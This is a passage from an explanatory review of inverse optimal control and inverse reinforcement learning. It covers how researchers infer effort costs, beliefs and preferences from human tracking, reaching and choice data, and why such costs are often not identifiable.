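6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 to the end of the recording, and multiply the probabilities from step 4.

The result is the probability of the whole recording under the candidate cost, and a search routine looks for the cost that makes that probability highest. Step 5 also gives an estimate of what the person believed at each moment. In a simulated reaching task, Schultheis and colleagues gave the algorithm only noisy recordings of the hand's position, and it recovered the simulated agent's beliefs about position, speed and acceleration quite accurately.

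### Noise that grows with the movement

Standard LQG assumes that the size of the noise is constant. In people, however, movements become more variable as the motor command gets stronger, and perceptual errors grow with the size of the stimulus (Weber's law).

A researcher who ignores this can mistake caution for a dislike of effort. Suppose, as an exaggerated case, that effort costs nothing and a person's movements scatter by half their length. Large movements are then risky, so the person does best to close only 80% of the gap at each step. The formula for *c* would give an effort cost of 0.31.

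With this kind of noise, the best *K* and *L* depend on each other, so Schultheis and colleagues find them with a 2005 method by Emanuel Todorov that alternately improves each one while holding the other fixed. The prediction in step 3 is also no longer a bell curve, so they approximate it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance.

They checked the algorithm by *parameter recovery*, which means simulating behaviour from known costs and testing whether the method recovers them. The simulated agents moved one joint to bring a hand to a target. Their cost had three weights, for effort along the way and for the hand's speed and acceleration at the end. With 100 simulated reaches per test, the typical error of the estimates was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. The error was 1.766 for a version that left out the movement-dependent noise, and 0.702 for one that replaced it with constant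 noise of the same average size. If these are natural logarithms, the full method was off by about 3%, the version without this noise by a factor of almost six, and the constant-noise version by a factor of two. The constant-noise version used information a researcher would not normally have, since calculating the average noise requires the true costs.

The full method did well partly because Schultheis and colleagues gave it the correct noise. They estimated only the costs and treated everything else as known, reasoning that movement researchers often have quite accurate models of people's noise but know little about their costs. For a real person, any error in the noise measurements will carry over into the inferred cost.

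The only real movements in the study came from a rhesus monkey, which reached from a central point to surrounding targets and held its hand there for a reward. Reaches simulated with the inferred costs looked much like the monkey's, which is encouraging, but we can't check the estimates against the monkey's true costs because nobody knows them.

The recording equipment adds noise too. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) cites an earlier result that one common way of inferring costs gives inconsistent estimates when the data are noisy, meaning that the estimates don't settle on the true cost however much data the researcher collects. The problem appears in the scalar example if recording errors make up a tenth of the variance in the measured gaps. An error that exaggerates the gap in one frame is gone by the next, so the person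 seems to have corrected it completely. Someone who closes 50% of each gap will seem to close 55%, and the researcher will infer a *c* of about 1.5 instead of 2. Schultheis and colleagues avoid this by including the recording noise in a version of their model.

### Tasks that are not linear

An arm with two joints doesn't fit the linear model, because the position of the hand is a curved function of the joint angles. Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to such tasks in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*. A curve is nearly straight over a short distance, so they approximate the task with a slightly different linear model at each time step. Planning a movement this way requires guessing a path and improving it repeatedly, but a researcher already has the path the person took and can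 fit the linear models around it once.

The new method also estimates the noise in the senses and muscles together with the costs, and it allows people's actions to vary for other reasons, using the causal-entropy rule from route choice. Straub and colleagues compared it with causal-entropy IRL, which has no model of imperfect sight. They simulated 50 movements for each of 100 sets of costs and noise levels. In the versions where the agents saw imperfectly, the median errors, as a percentage of the true values, were:

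| Simulated task | New method | Causal-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Moving to a target in a plane | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

These figures combine errors in costs and noise levels, and causal-entropy IRL estimated the noise levels especially badly. Straub and colleagues call the first two tasks human behavioural tasks because researchers use similar ones with people, but all the movements came from simulated agents. The table therefore shows how well the method works when its assumptions about the agent are correct. Even then, half the estimates in the last task were off by more than 41%.

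A further simulation shows how the effects of poor sight can look like a preference. An agent has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. It sees its own position less clearly the further it is from the light, so it first goes towards the light, away from the target, to find out where it is. An observer might conclude that the agent likes being near the light.

Straub and colleagues simulated 100 such movements by an agent with no preference for the light, and included a term for such a preference in the cost they were fitting. Their method estimated this preference to be close to zero and attributed the detour to poor sight. Causal-entropy IRL inferred a preference for the lit side of the room. A robot with good sensors trained on the cost from causal-entropy IRL would make unnecessary detours.

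The method can still go wrong if a person's beliefs don't resemble a single bell curve, for example if they think the target is in one of two places. Straub and colleagues also expect ambiguous solutions when there are many parameters to estimate. The researcher has to know the form of the task's dynamics and noise in advance, even if some of the parameter values are unknown.

### Four models of a person following a target

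The tracking study by Straub and Rothkopf is the main application of these ideas to human data. They set out to measure eyesight, which vision scientists normally do with hundreds of short trials in which people make a forced choice between two answers. In 2015, Kathryn Bonnen and colleagues proposed having people follow a moving target instead, which is faster and less tedious. But people's eyesight looked considerably worse in the tracking data than in the forced choices. Straub and Rothkopf suspected that the analysis was attributing delays and errors to poor eyesight when they had other causes.

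They compared four models, each of which contains the one before it as a special case.

| Model | Assumption about the person | What the researcher estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | The cursor is always at the person's best estimate of where the target is | Error in seeing the target |
| Optimal actor | The person has to move the cursor, and wants only to keep it on the target | Also error in seeing the cursor, and scatter of the hand |
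| Bounded actor | Movement has a cost too | Also *c* |
| Subjective actor | The person may also be wrong about how the target moves | Also the size of the jumps and changes of velocity that the person expects |

The optimal actor follows the instructed cost but sees and moves imperfectly. If noise alone explained why people depart from the instruction, this model should account for their behaviour as well as the bounded actor does, and the bounded actor's estimate of *c* should be close to zero. The comparison includes the subjective actor because false beliefs can make someone appear to have an effort cost when they don't.

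Straub and Rothkopf first tested parameter recovery on 200 simulated people, using the subjective actor. With two minutes of tracking, the 95% interval for the error in seeing the target ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. In simulations they cite for comparison, 800 forced-choice trials, which would take about 20 minutes, gave an interval of 0.6 to 1.6.

They also fitted all four models to data simulated from the bounded and subjective actors. The ideal observer and the optimal actor, which have no effort cost, both overestimated the error in seeing, the ideal observer by more. When nothing else in a model can produce a lag, the fit can only explain it by increasing that error. Model comparison identified the model that had generated the data in every case.

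A reviewer of the paper pointed out that several of the estimates trade off against each other. For example, the data can look much the same if the person sees the target a little worse and the cursor a little better. Straub and Rothkopf replied that these trade-offs hold only within a narrow range, and that the recovery tests show the method can separate the parameters. This is a fair answer for data that the model produced, but the tests don't show what happens when real people differ from all four models.

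### What three people's tracking showed

The main data set came from Bonnen's experiment and had three participants. They used a mouse to keep a small red cursor on a blurred spot that moved at random against a flickering background. The spot came in six widths, and the wider it was, the fainter it looked. Each person completed 20 trials of 20 seconds at each width, or 40 minutes of tracking in total.

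For each person, Straub and Rothkopf estimated the error in seeing the target separately for each width, but kept the effort cost, the scatter of the hand and the error in seeing the cursor the same across widths. This is the strategy from the two-person example, where changing the visibility distinguished poor eyesight from a dislike of movement. To remove the reaction delay, they shifted the cursor recordings by 12 frames, or a fifth of a second. Including the delay in the model itself made no appreciable difference to the fit.

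They scored each model by an estimate of how well it would predict new data, so that extra parameters alone wouldn't improve a model's score. They converted the scores into weights that add up to 1 across the four models. The subjective actor had a weight above 0.98 for all three people. The ideal observer's weight was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

A second comparison used the *cross-correlogram*, which shows how strongly the cursor's velocity at each moment correlates with the target's velocity some time earlier. A high, narrow peak at a short delay means the person follows closely, and a low, broad one means they respond slowly and gradually. Straub and Rothkopf simulated tracking from the fitted models and correlated the simulated cross-correlograms with the real ones. The correlation was 0.86 for the subjective actor and 0.61 for the ideal observer.

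Comparing the optimal actor with the bounded actor tests whether effort matters. The two models without an effort cost fitted worst, and adding that cost improved the fit more than any other change. Adding false beliefs made a smaller difference. Two of the three people seemed to believe, wrongly, that the target had a velocity of its own, but the third hardly seemed to believe this. The three also differed in how much they minded moving.

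So noise in perception and movement, at least as these models describe it, doesn't explain how the three people tracked the target. They behaved as though moving the cursor had a cost that the instruction didn't mention. It's less clear what that cost consists of. The cursor in the model has no mass and can reach any speed instantly, whereas a real hand takes time to accelerate. Someone who cared only about staying on the target would also lag behind it for that reason, and this delay would probably raise the estimate of *c*. None of the experiments varied how hard the cursor was to move, which would have tested more directly whether *c* measures effort.

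The weights also look more decisive than they are. Between two models, a weight of 0.98 requires a lead of only about 8 points on the criterion, summed over 40 minutes of data. The models assume that the noise in each frame is independent of the noise in the previous one. That is doubtful at 60 frames a second, because a hand that is off course in one frame is usually still off course in the next, so the recordings may contain less independent evidence than the criterion assumes. If they contained a tenth as much, a lead of 8 points would shrink to 0.8, and the weight would fall from 0.98 to about 0.6. When a reviewer raised this problem, Straub and Rothkopf acknowledged that the assumption could distort the scores but saw no reason why it should favour one model over another. The ideal observer was so far behind that it would probably lose anyway. The case for false beliefs is less secure,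 because they improved the fit by less.

Two other data sets gave similar results. In one, three people followed a target with a finger while the experimenters varied how erratically it moved. The subjective actor fitted two of them best, and the bounded actor fitted the third best. Straub and Rothkopf also fitted the models to four of the five conditions and used them to predict the fifth. The subjective actor predicted best in every case except one condition for one person, and its estimates of each person's eyesight were the most consistent. In the other data set, a human, two macaques and a marmoset followed a moving pattern with their eyes, and the subjective actor was again the best of the four models. The best model always included an effort cost.

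### The remaining discrepancy in eyesight

The three people in the main data set had also done a forced-choice task with the same blurred spots, which independently measured how well they saw. If the best model correctly separates eyesight from effort, its estimates of eyesight should agree with that measure.

The two measures rise and fall together, with correlations above 0.88 for every person, but they differ in size. In the five conditions where the spot was easier to see, the subjective actor's estimate of the error in seeing was on average 2.39 times the forced-choice value, and the ideal observer's was 3.46 times that value. For the faintest spot, the factors were 4.40 and 5.87.

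The original paper reported a much better match, with factors of 1.20 and 1.73. Straub and Rothkopf (2024) explained in *Correction* that their code had multiplied the forced-choice values by √2 instead of dividing by it. They said that this didn't change any conclusion qualitatively. That is true of the ranking of the models, and the error didn't affect the fits to the tracking data or the inferred effort costs. But it does change how much the subjective actor seems to explain. This model removed almost three quarters of the ideal observer's excess over the forced-choice value in the original figures, but it removes less than half in the corrected ones, and its estimate is still more than twice the forced-choice value.

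Some of the discrepancy may come from the conversion between the two tasks. In the forced-choice task people saw each spot for 15 frames, whereas the tracking models estimate the error for a single frame. Straub and Rothkopf assumed that people combined the 15 frames perfectly, and multiplied the forced-choice values by √15, or about 3.9. If people combined them less than perfectly, the single-frame error in that task would be smaller and the discrepancy larger. Results from different forced-choice tasks also often differ by more than the theory predicts, because attention and memory affect them.

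Straub and Rothkopf suggest several things their models may lack. Perhaps people give up following a very faint target even though they can still see it, in which case *c* would vary with width. Or the visual system may average over a longer time when contrast is low, which would delay the response. Computation may also have a cost, separate from the cost of movement.

All of these affect the inferred cost as well as the estimate of eyesight. If the model makes people's sight look more than twice as bad as it is, something else is slowing them down, and a better model might attribute that to a larger effort cost, a slower visual system or the mechanics of the arm. The present estimates of *c* are therefore good evidence that the instructed cost is incomplete, but weak evidence of how much these people minded moving.

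### Comparing effort between people and tasks

The value of *c* also depends on the units. In Straub and Rothkopf's model, the action is the cursor's velocity, and they use *c* = 0.5 in simulations meant to resemble real tracking. With time measured in seconds, this is equivalent to *c* = 1,800 in the scalar example, where *u* is the distance moved in one frame. In both cases, the person closes about 2.3% of the gap per frame, or half of it in half a second. Researchers can compare *c* between people who did the same task under the same model, but they can't compare raw values from studies with different conventions.

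Another experiment expresses the cost of moving the eyes in a unit that is easier to interpret, the chance of detecting an event. *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) describes a task in which people watched two places on a screen for a brief event but could look at only one at a time. When the events were long and easy to catch, people became slightly worse with practice. A model in which every shift of gaze has a cost explained this. As people learned how long the events lasted, they moved their eyes less and accepted a few more misses. They were willing to give up about 1.55 percentage points of their chance of detecting the event to avoid one shift of gaze, and this figure was similar across people and conditions. Without any further adjustment, the model also predicted how people's gaze changed over the trials.

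Both tasks are simple and last only seconds at a time. According to Rothkopf and Hayhoe, nobody has yet applied inverse methods that allow for imperfect perception to longer natural tasks, and it is unclear whether they would scale. Squared costs are also limiting because they can't represent every goal. Studies of throwing and of reproducing a distance have found costs of other shapes.

The three human and animal data sets also contain at most seven people, too few to show how effort costs vary in a population. *Study protocol TransTAM*, which describes planned research on emotional disorders and their treatment, includes the tracking task and a plan to estimate each participant's effort cost from about five minutes of data. In the simulations, that was enough to recover the parameters of a person who fits the model. A larger sample would show how much people differ in *c*, but it would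 not explain why their eyesight appears so much worse in tracking than in forced-choice tasks.

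## Why several costs can explain the same behaviour

If two costs lead to exactly the same behaviour, even unlimited data can't distinguish them. A cost is *identifiable* if unlimited data could single it out. Whether a cost is identifiable depends on what the researcher assumes, for example that the person understands the task. If such an assumption is false, the model is *misspecified*, and the method may single out the wrong cost.

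### Zeros, scales and constants

If every cost is zero, any behaviour is optimal. The Boltzmann rule excludes this explanation, because under it someone whose costs were all zero would choose at random, which people rarely do. But rescaling all the costs still leaves the predicted choices unchanged if α changes to match, as in the route experiment.

Adding the same amount to the cost of every step makes no difference either, provided that the task takes the same number of steps whatever the person does. Otherwise, it does matter. In the town with the fork, adding 1 unit to every road makes the west side less attractive, because the west route uses two roads and the east route uses only one.

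### Potential shaping

A much larger family of costs leaves behaviour unchanged in a less obvious way. Rawat and Rust trace the result to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues, who called it *potential-based reward shaping*. Give each state *s* any number *h*(*s*), and change the reward to

new *r*(*s*,*a*) = *r*(*s*,*a*) + β × expected *h*(next state) − *h*(*s*)

It is as if the person received *h* on arriving in a state and paid it back on leaving. Over a whole path, the additions come to

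(β*h*(*s*₁) − *h*(*s*₀)) + β(β*h*(*s*₂) − *h*(*s*₁)) + β²(β*h*(*s*₃) − *h*(*s*₂)) + … = −*h*(*s*₀)

Every term except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The first term depends only on where the person started, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. The probabilities under the Boltzmann rule don't change either, because the value of every action in a state falls by the same *h*(*s*) and the rule depends only on differences between those values.

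We can try this in the town, where a minute costs 0.5 units and a hill costs 2, by adding 3 units to the cost of the road that leads to the junction and subtracting 3 from the cost of each road that leaves it.

| Road | Original cost | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|
| West road to the junction, 4 minutes, flat | 2 | 5 |
| Junction to destination, 8 minutes, flat | 4 | 1 |
| Junction to destination, 6 minutes, hilly | 5 | 2 |
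| East road to destination, 12 minutes, flat | 6 | 6 |

With either set of costs, 58% of people take the west road and 73% of those then choose the flat road. We could not tell which costs are right, however many walks we observed. But under the shaped costs, people strongly dislike the first road and hardly mind the ones after it.

The original and shaped costs predict different behaviour when the town changes. If builders reroute the west road so that it bypasses the junction and still reaches the destination in 4 minutes, the original costs predict that 98% of people will take it, and the shaped costs predict 73%. Rawat and Rust note more generally that rewards which are equivalent under one transition rule can predict different behaviour under another.

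The earlier analysis of the town avoided this problem by assuming that every flat minute costs the same. That assumption rules out the shaped costs, under which 4 flat minutes cost 5 units and 8 flat minutes cost 1. The weights for minutes and hills were therefore identifiable, up to their scale, because the researcher restricted the possible costs. A neural network that can assign any cost to any road is not restricted in this way.

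In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues proposed a network with one part for the reward and another to absorb the shaping term. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged "ant". After the experimenters disabled two legs, an ant trained by an imitation method could no longer move properly, but one that used the separated reward developed a new crawling gait. The proof that this separation works requires that outcomes are certain and that the reward depends only on the state. An effort cost depends on the action, so the proof doesn't cover it.

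### Perfect fits

With |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, there are |*S*| × |*A*| rewards to find. Behaviour provides only |*S*| × (|*A*| − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves one number per state undetermined, which matches the free choice of *h* in each state.

Economists often make up for the missing information by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust give the example of a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction, in which Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of zero from then on. In a tracking task, a researcher might assume that keeping the hand still has no cost apart from the distance to the target. If holding still is tiring, the inferred costs of all the other movements will be wrong too, but the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly.

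Rawat and Rust mention a reward that always fits, the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action. In the town, the cost of a road would then just measure how rarely people take it. With this reward and α set to 1, the soft value of every state is log(1), or zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. Future value therefore adds nothing to the calculation, and the fit is perfect whatever the researcher assumes about the person's patience or beliefs. If the form of the cost is unrestricted, a good fit to behaviour in one task cannot show that those assumptions are right.

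### Effort cost or false belief

In the simple tracking task, where each movement *u* changes the gap *x* to *x* + *u*, a false belief can look like an effort cost. Suppose two people both close half of the gap at every step. One has an effort cost of *c* = 2 and knows exactly how the cursor responds. The other has no effort cost but thinks each movement is twice as effective as it is. This person makes a movement half as long as the gap and expects it to close the gap completely.

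Their recordings are identical, so a researcher who assumes their beliefs are correct will infer *c* = 2 for both, and more data will only increase the researcher's confidence.

The experimenter can tell the two people apart by increasing the penalty for error. If the penalty is four times as large, effort matters a quarter as much in comparison, so the first person's *c* falls from 2 to 0.5. By the formula from the previous section, they will then close 73% of the gap at each step. The second person was already trying to close the whole gap, so they will still close half of it. The response of someone with a moderate effort cost and a milder false belief will fall in between.

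| Effort cost *c* | Believed effect of a movement | Gap closed per step | Gap closed with errors four times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 1.5 times the real effect | 50% | 61% |
| 0 | Twice the real effect | 50% | 50% |

With two levels of stakes, the researcher can estimate both the effort cost and the belief, but only if people care four times as much about errors when the experimenter charges four times as much for them. If a person with *c* = 2 and correct beliefs comes to care only twice as much, they will close 62% of the gap. The person in the middle row closes almost the same share, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the person with correct beliefs misunderstands the cursor.

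Practice may also help distinguish the two explanations. The person with the false belief expects each movement to close the gap but sees half of it remain, so they have a reason to change their mind, whereas the person who dislikes moving sees what they expected. An increase in the fraction closed over many trials would therefore suggest a false belief, although practice can also make moving less tiring.

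### Inferring beliefs when the reward is known

Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), took the reward as known and inferred what people believed about the task. Their method assumes that a person follows the soft value rule but calculates the values with their own transition rule instead of the real one. It then looks for the transition rule that makes the person's actions most probable.

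Even when the reward is known, one task isn't enough to work out what a person believes their actions do. If the person is heading for a target, we can explain anything they do by supposing that they believe every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals and assume that the person holds the same beliefs in all of them. They also try a version that assumes the person's beliefs are similar to what the actions really do.

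In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a different task. The players crashed a lot and seemed to underestimate gravity. The inferred beliefs described a game that ran more slowly than the real one, and explained the players' actions better than the real physics did.

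Nobody knows what the players believed, so Reddy and colleagues tested the estimate by using it to help the players. When a player fired a thruster, a program worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. They also gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 when asked whether their intended actions were carried out, compared with 2.75 without help.

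This is good evidence that the estimate was useful, but weaker evidence that it was accurate, because the assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might make the game easier for anyone. The method also can't detect an effort cost, because it assumes players care only about the stated goal. Unassisted players performed 18 actions a minute and assisted players performed 84. If the unassisted players disliked pressing buttons, the method would have had to attribute their inactivity to a false belief about the physics, which would be the reverse of the mistake in the tracking example.

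Reddy and colleagues say their method could in principle work with unknown rewards, but the right beliefs usually become too difficult to find. In a grid-world simulation of users with mistaken beliefs, causal-entropy IRL failed to learn the rewards when it assumed the beliefs were correct. It succeeded when the researchers first learned the users' beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance, but much worse than the two-step method. If people may have an implicit cost in every task, it is hard to find a first set of tasks in which the reward really is known.

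### Effort cost or expectation

Beliefs about where a target is likely to be can also resemble effort. Imagine someone who throws a bean bag at a target that they can't see very well. If their throws fall short, they may be saving effort, or they may expect targets to be closer than this one is. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, studied this problem with a model of single actions. One version of the cost is

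cost = *w* × (target distance − throw distance)² + (1 − *w*) × (throw distance)²

where *w* = 1 means that effort costs nothing. Errors in seeing and throwing are proportional to distance. The best throw to aim for is then

aim = *w* × (expected distance)^*k* × (distance as seen)^(1 − *k*) × a correction for noise

where *k* is the weight the person gives to their expectation. It rises as the target gets harder to see.

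The effort weight and the expected distance appear in this formula only as the product *w* × (expected distance)^*k*. Suppose the target is so hard to see that *k* is one half. A person with *w* = 0.9 who expects targets at 1.5 metres then throws exactly like a person with no effort cost who expects them at about 1.2 metres, and no number of throws under these conditions would distinguish the two.

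If the target becomes clearer, so that the error in seeing it halves, *k* falls to 0.2. Expectation then matters less but effort matters as much as before, so the person with no effort cost now throws about 6.5% further than the other.

Straub and colleagues simulated this experiment, with 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility, and recovered both the effort cost and the expectation well. With 90 trials at only one level, the estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated, so a larger effort cost could offset a higher expectation. They found a similar ambiguity when they replaced the effort term with a greater penalty for overshooting than for undershooting. In both cases, fixing either the cost or the expectation at its true value improved the estimates.

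The ambiguity affects real data too. Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to people who threw bean bags, slid a virtual puck or produced a given force. In their example from the force task, estimates of what the person expected varied greatly with the cost function. In their example from the puck task, the data didn't clearly favour any cost function.

A person may also have no separate expectation and cost, and may simply have learned which response works. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, tested this with pairs of conditions that differed in both the distribution of targets and the cost of errors but had the same best policy. When the experimenter switches from one condition to the other, a person who has learned the distribution and the cost separately has to update both, while a person who has learned responses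 by trial and error has no reason to change anything. They found support for separate expectations and costs in a task about timing an interval, but not in a visuomotor rotation task, where people have to correct for a rotation between their movement and what they see. In tasks like the second, the inferred cost may summarise a learned response without describing anything the person weighs up.

### Preferences and irrationality

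The examples so far involved specific departures from the ideal, such as one false belief. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what we can infer from the behaviour of people who might be irrational in any way. They model a person as a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases.

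For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer can't help. If some people avoid a hill, for example, all of these accounts fit:

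- They dislike hills and plan sensibly.
- They want nothing, and always take the flat road out of habit.
- They value taking the flat road for its own sake and look no further ahead.
- They love hills, and their planning is so perverse that they always do the opposite of what they want.

A machine given only a person's behaviour has no safe way to act on their behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the machine follows, there is a possible reward under which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

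Choosing the simplest account does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A few extra lines can turn any such program into one for a strange account. The new program applies the planner to the reward to get the policy, then builds either a planner that always produces this policy or a reward that favours it. So the strange accounts are never much more complicated than the sensible one. For example, two minus signs are enough to turn a love of hills into a dislike of them and sensible planning into its opposite.

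Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is considerably more complicated than the strange ones. It has to specify people's biases in detail, for instance how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and the same person may change their mind. They offer this part as a conjecture, without proof. The shortest way to describe human behaviour may in fact be to describe what people want and how they plan. Their argument would still hold, because simplicity would at best favour the sensible account only slightly.

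A stronger objection is that the result depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the sensible account could be a single character and every other account extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra lines are short, but they add that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Choosing a language because it favours the sensible account would build assumptions about people into the language.

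Explaining biases as the best use of limited mental resources would also restrict the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and they reject its assumption that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

To choose among costs that explain the same behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann propose making *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People attribute desires and mistakes to each other all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Boltzmann rationality is one example, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong because it treats mistakes as noise when many are systematic. They suggest that a few weaker assumptions, combined with data, might be enough.

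The argument therefore doesn't rule out inverse reinforcement learning, but it shows that the results always depend on assumptions that behaviour can't confirm. Some of these assumptions are quite safe in a short laboratory task, such as the assumption that participants who keep a cursor near its target aren't trying to lose it. It is less safe to assume that they know how the cursor responds, and this assumption greatly affects the inferred effort cost.

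### Changing the rules of the task

If we accept that people are optimising, changing the task can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. Rerouting the west road separated two sets of costs that had been indistinguishable. Rawat and Rust cite a general result by Cao and colleagues (2021) that we can identify rewards up to a constant if we observe the person in two environments with sufficiently different transition rules. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that we can identify both the rewards and the discount factor by observing experts with different planning horizons.

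Changing only the payments can't reveal which set of costs is right. Suppose the town charges a toll on the hilly road. The original and shaped costs both rise by the toll and still differ only by shaping, so they predict the same response. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of a toll therefore doesn't need to know which set is right. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 showing that some predictions are reliable even when the reward is only partly identified.

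Payments can fix the scale of the cost, however. If a person will climb a hill for £2 but not for less, the climb costs them £2, and researchers can compare that figure between people as long as money matters equally to each of them.

### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) works out how much a learner can find out from a series of tasks. It assumes that a person always optimises the sum of the reward for the present task, which the learner knows, and a personal reward that stays the same in every task. In the paper's driving example, the task reward might be for parking successfully, and the personal reward might include courtesy to other drivers. In an experiment, the task reward would correspond to the instructed cost, and the personal reward to whatever the person adds to it.

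If the learner can choose the tasks, it can identify the personal reward up to a constant by making a series of offers. Suppose a person can either hold a heavy handle or rest, where resting has a personal reward of 0 and holding has one between −1 and 1. The person rests when offered no payment, so the reward for holding is at most 0. They hold for a payment of 0.5, so the reward is at least −0.5. They rest when offered 0.25, so the reward is at most −0.25. Each offer halves the range, and after seven offers its midpoint is within 0.01 of the true value.

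The learner can do this for all states at once by giving the person in each state a choice between staying there and moving to the same reference state. The number of tasks then depends only on the accuracy required, not the number of states. The learner would need more tasks with real people, because someone who is close to indifferent will not always choose the same option.

This result avoids the problem of shaping because Amin and colleagues attach rewards to states rather than actions. Shaping would usually add different amounts to the rewards for staying and for moving, which a reward that depends only on the state can't represent. To study effort, a researcher would have to include the person's latest movement in the state.

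The constant remains unknown for the reason given earlier, but Amin and colleagues prove that everything else about the reward can be determined. To distinguish two candidate rewards that differ by more than a constant, an experimenter can set the task reward to the negative of the second. If the second candidate is right, the total is zero everywhere and the person has no reason to prefer any action. If the first is right, some states are still better than others, and the person's choices in a suitable task will reveal this.

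When someone else chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify the personal reward, because the same task might come up every day, which is the ordinary inverse problem. The learner can still become useful by copying what the person did before. Amin and colleagues consider a learner that proposes a policy for each new task and receives a demonstration only if its proposal is worse than the person's best policy by more than a tolerance ε. The learner keeps a region of personal rewards that might be true and acts as if the one at the centre were correct. After each mistake, it discards the half of the region that fits the demonstration less well and encloses the rest in a new ellipsoid.

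They prove that the number of mistakes is at most

2*d*(*d* + 1) × log(4√*d* / ε)

where *d* is the number of features in the personal reward. For 10 features and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks there are. No method can avoid mistakes entirely. In the worst case, the number must grow at least in proportion to *d*. A machine might also go a long time without making a mistake and then meet an unfamiliar task that depends on a part of the personal reward it has never had to learn.

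Laboratory experiments often fall between these two cases, because the equipment is fixed but the experimenter can change the payments. Amin and colleagues show that the learner can then identify the personal reward only if the available policies differ enough in every feature. If every way of completing the task involves holding the handle equally long, the experimenter can't learn how much the person minds holding it by changing the payments, and would have to add a way that involves less holding.

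## How an inferred cost is compared with the instructed one

The difference between an inferred cost and the instructed one can't be interpreted on its own, because its size depends on the value chosen for α. In the route experiment, the instructed cost was 0.5 units per minute and nothing per hill, and the inferred cost was 0.5 units per minute and 2 per hill. Subtracting the instructed weights from the inferred ones gives a difference of 2 units per hill, but only when α is set to 1.

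### Why raw weights mislead

One way to remove the arbitrary scale is to make the weights add up to 1. Time in minutes then has a weight of 0.2 and hills 0.8, so people seem to care mostly about hills. If the researcher records time in hours instead, an hour costs 30 units. The same calculation then gives time a weight of 0.94 and hills 0.06, even though people's choices are the same.

Other ways of fixing the scale have similar problems. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of reaching, criticises an earlier "pivot" normalisation for strongly constraining how large the weights can be relative to each other.

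Treating the two costs as lists of numbers and measuring the distance between them doesn't show how differently they rank behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward function can be very far from a hundred times itself, even though multiplying it leaves the ranking of all behaviour unchanged. A very small reward function is also close to its exact opposite, which reverses the ranking. Potential shaping can further change the numbers without affecting behaviour.

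A feature with a large weight doesn't necessarily contribute much to the total cost. The person who halves the gap at every step has a weight of 2 on squared movement and 1 on the squared gap. If the gap starts at 10 millimetres, their total cost is 200 units. Movement accounts for only 67 of those units, because the movements are smaller than the gaps. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, inferred a cost for people's reaching movements that combines mechanical energy with joint acceleration. The two have different units, so comparing their weights doesn't show which contributes more.

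### Exchange rates

An exchange rate avoids most of these problems. People in the route experiment accept up to 4 extra minutes to avoid a hill, whether the researcher measures time in minutes or hours. Under the instructed cost they would accept none. In the tracking task, a person with *c* = 2 acts as if a 10-millimetre movement were as bad as a 14-millimetre gap lasting one step.

Exchange rates are also easy to check, because an experimenter can offer the trade directly. But an exchange rate compares only two features at a time, and it may not be a single number if the cost comes from a neural network.

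### The instructed cost as a special case

A researcher also needs to know whether the data rule out the instructed cost. One way to test this is to fit two models, one with only the instructed cost and one that adds further terms. The comparison of tracking models with and without an effort cost was a test of this kind.

In the route experiment, the simpler model has a weight only for minutes. With 100 choices between each pair of routes, its best fit gives every option a probability of 50%. The richer model adds a weight for hills and gives probabilities of 73% and 27%, which makes the observed choices more than three billion times as probable. An extra weight almost always improves the fit a little, but if people didn't mind hills, it would make the choices more than about seven times as probable only one time in twenty.

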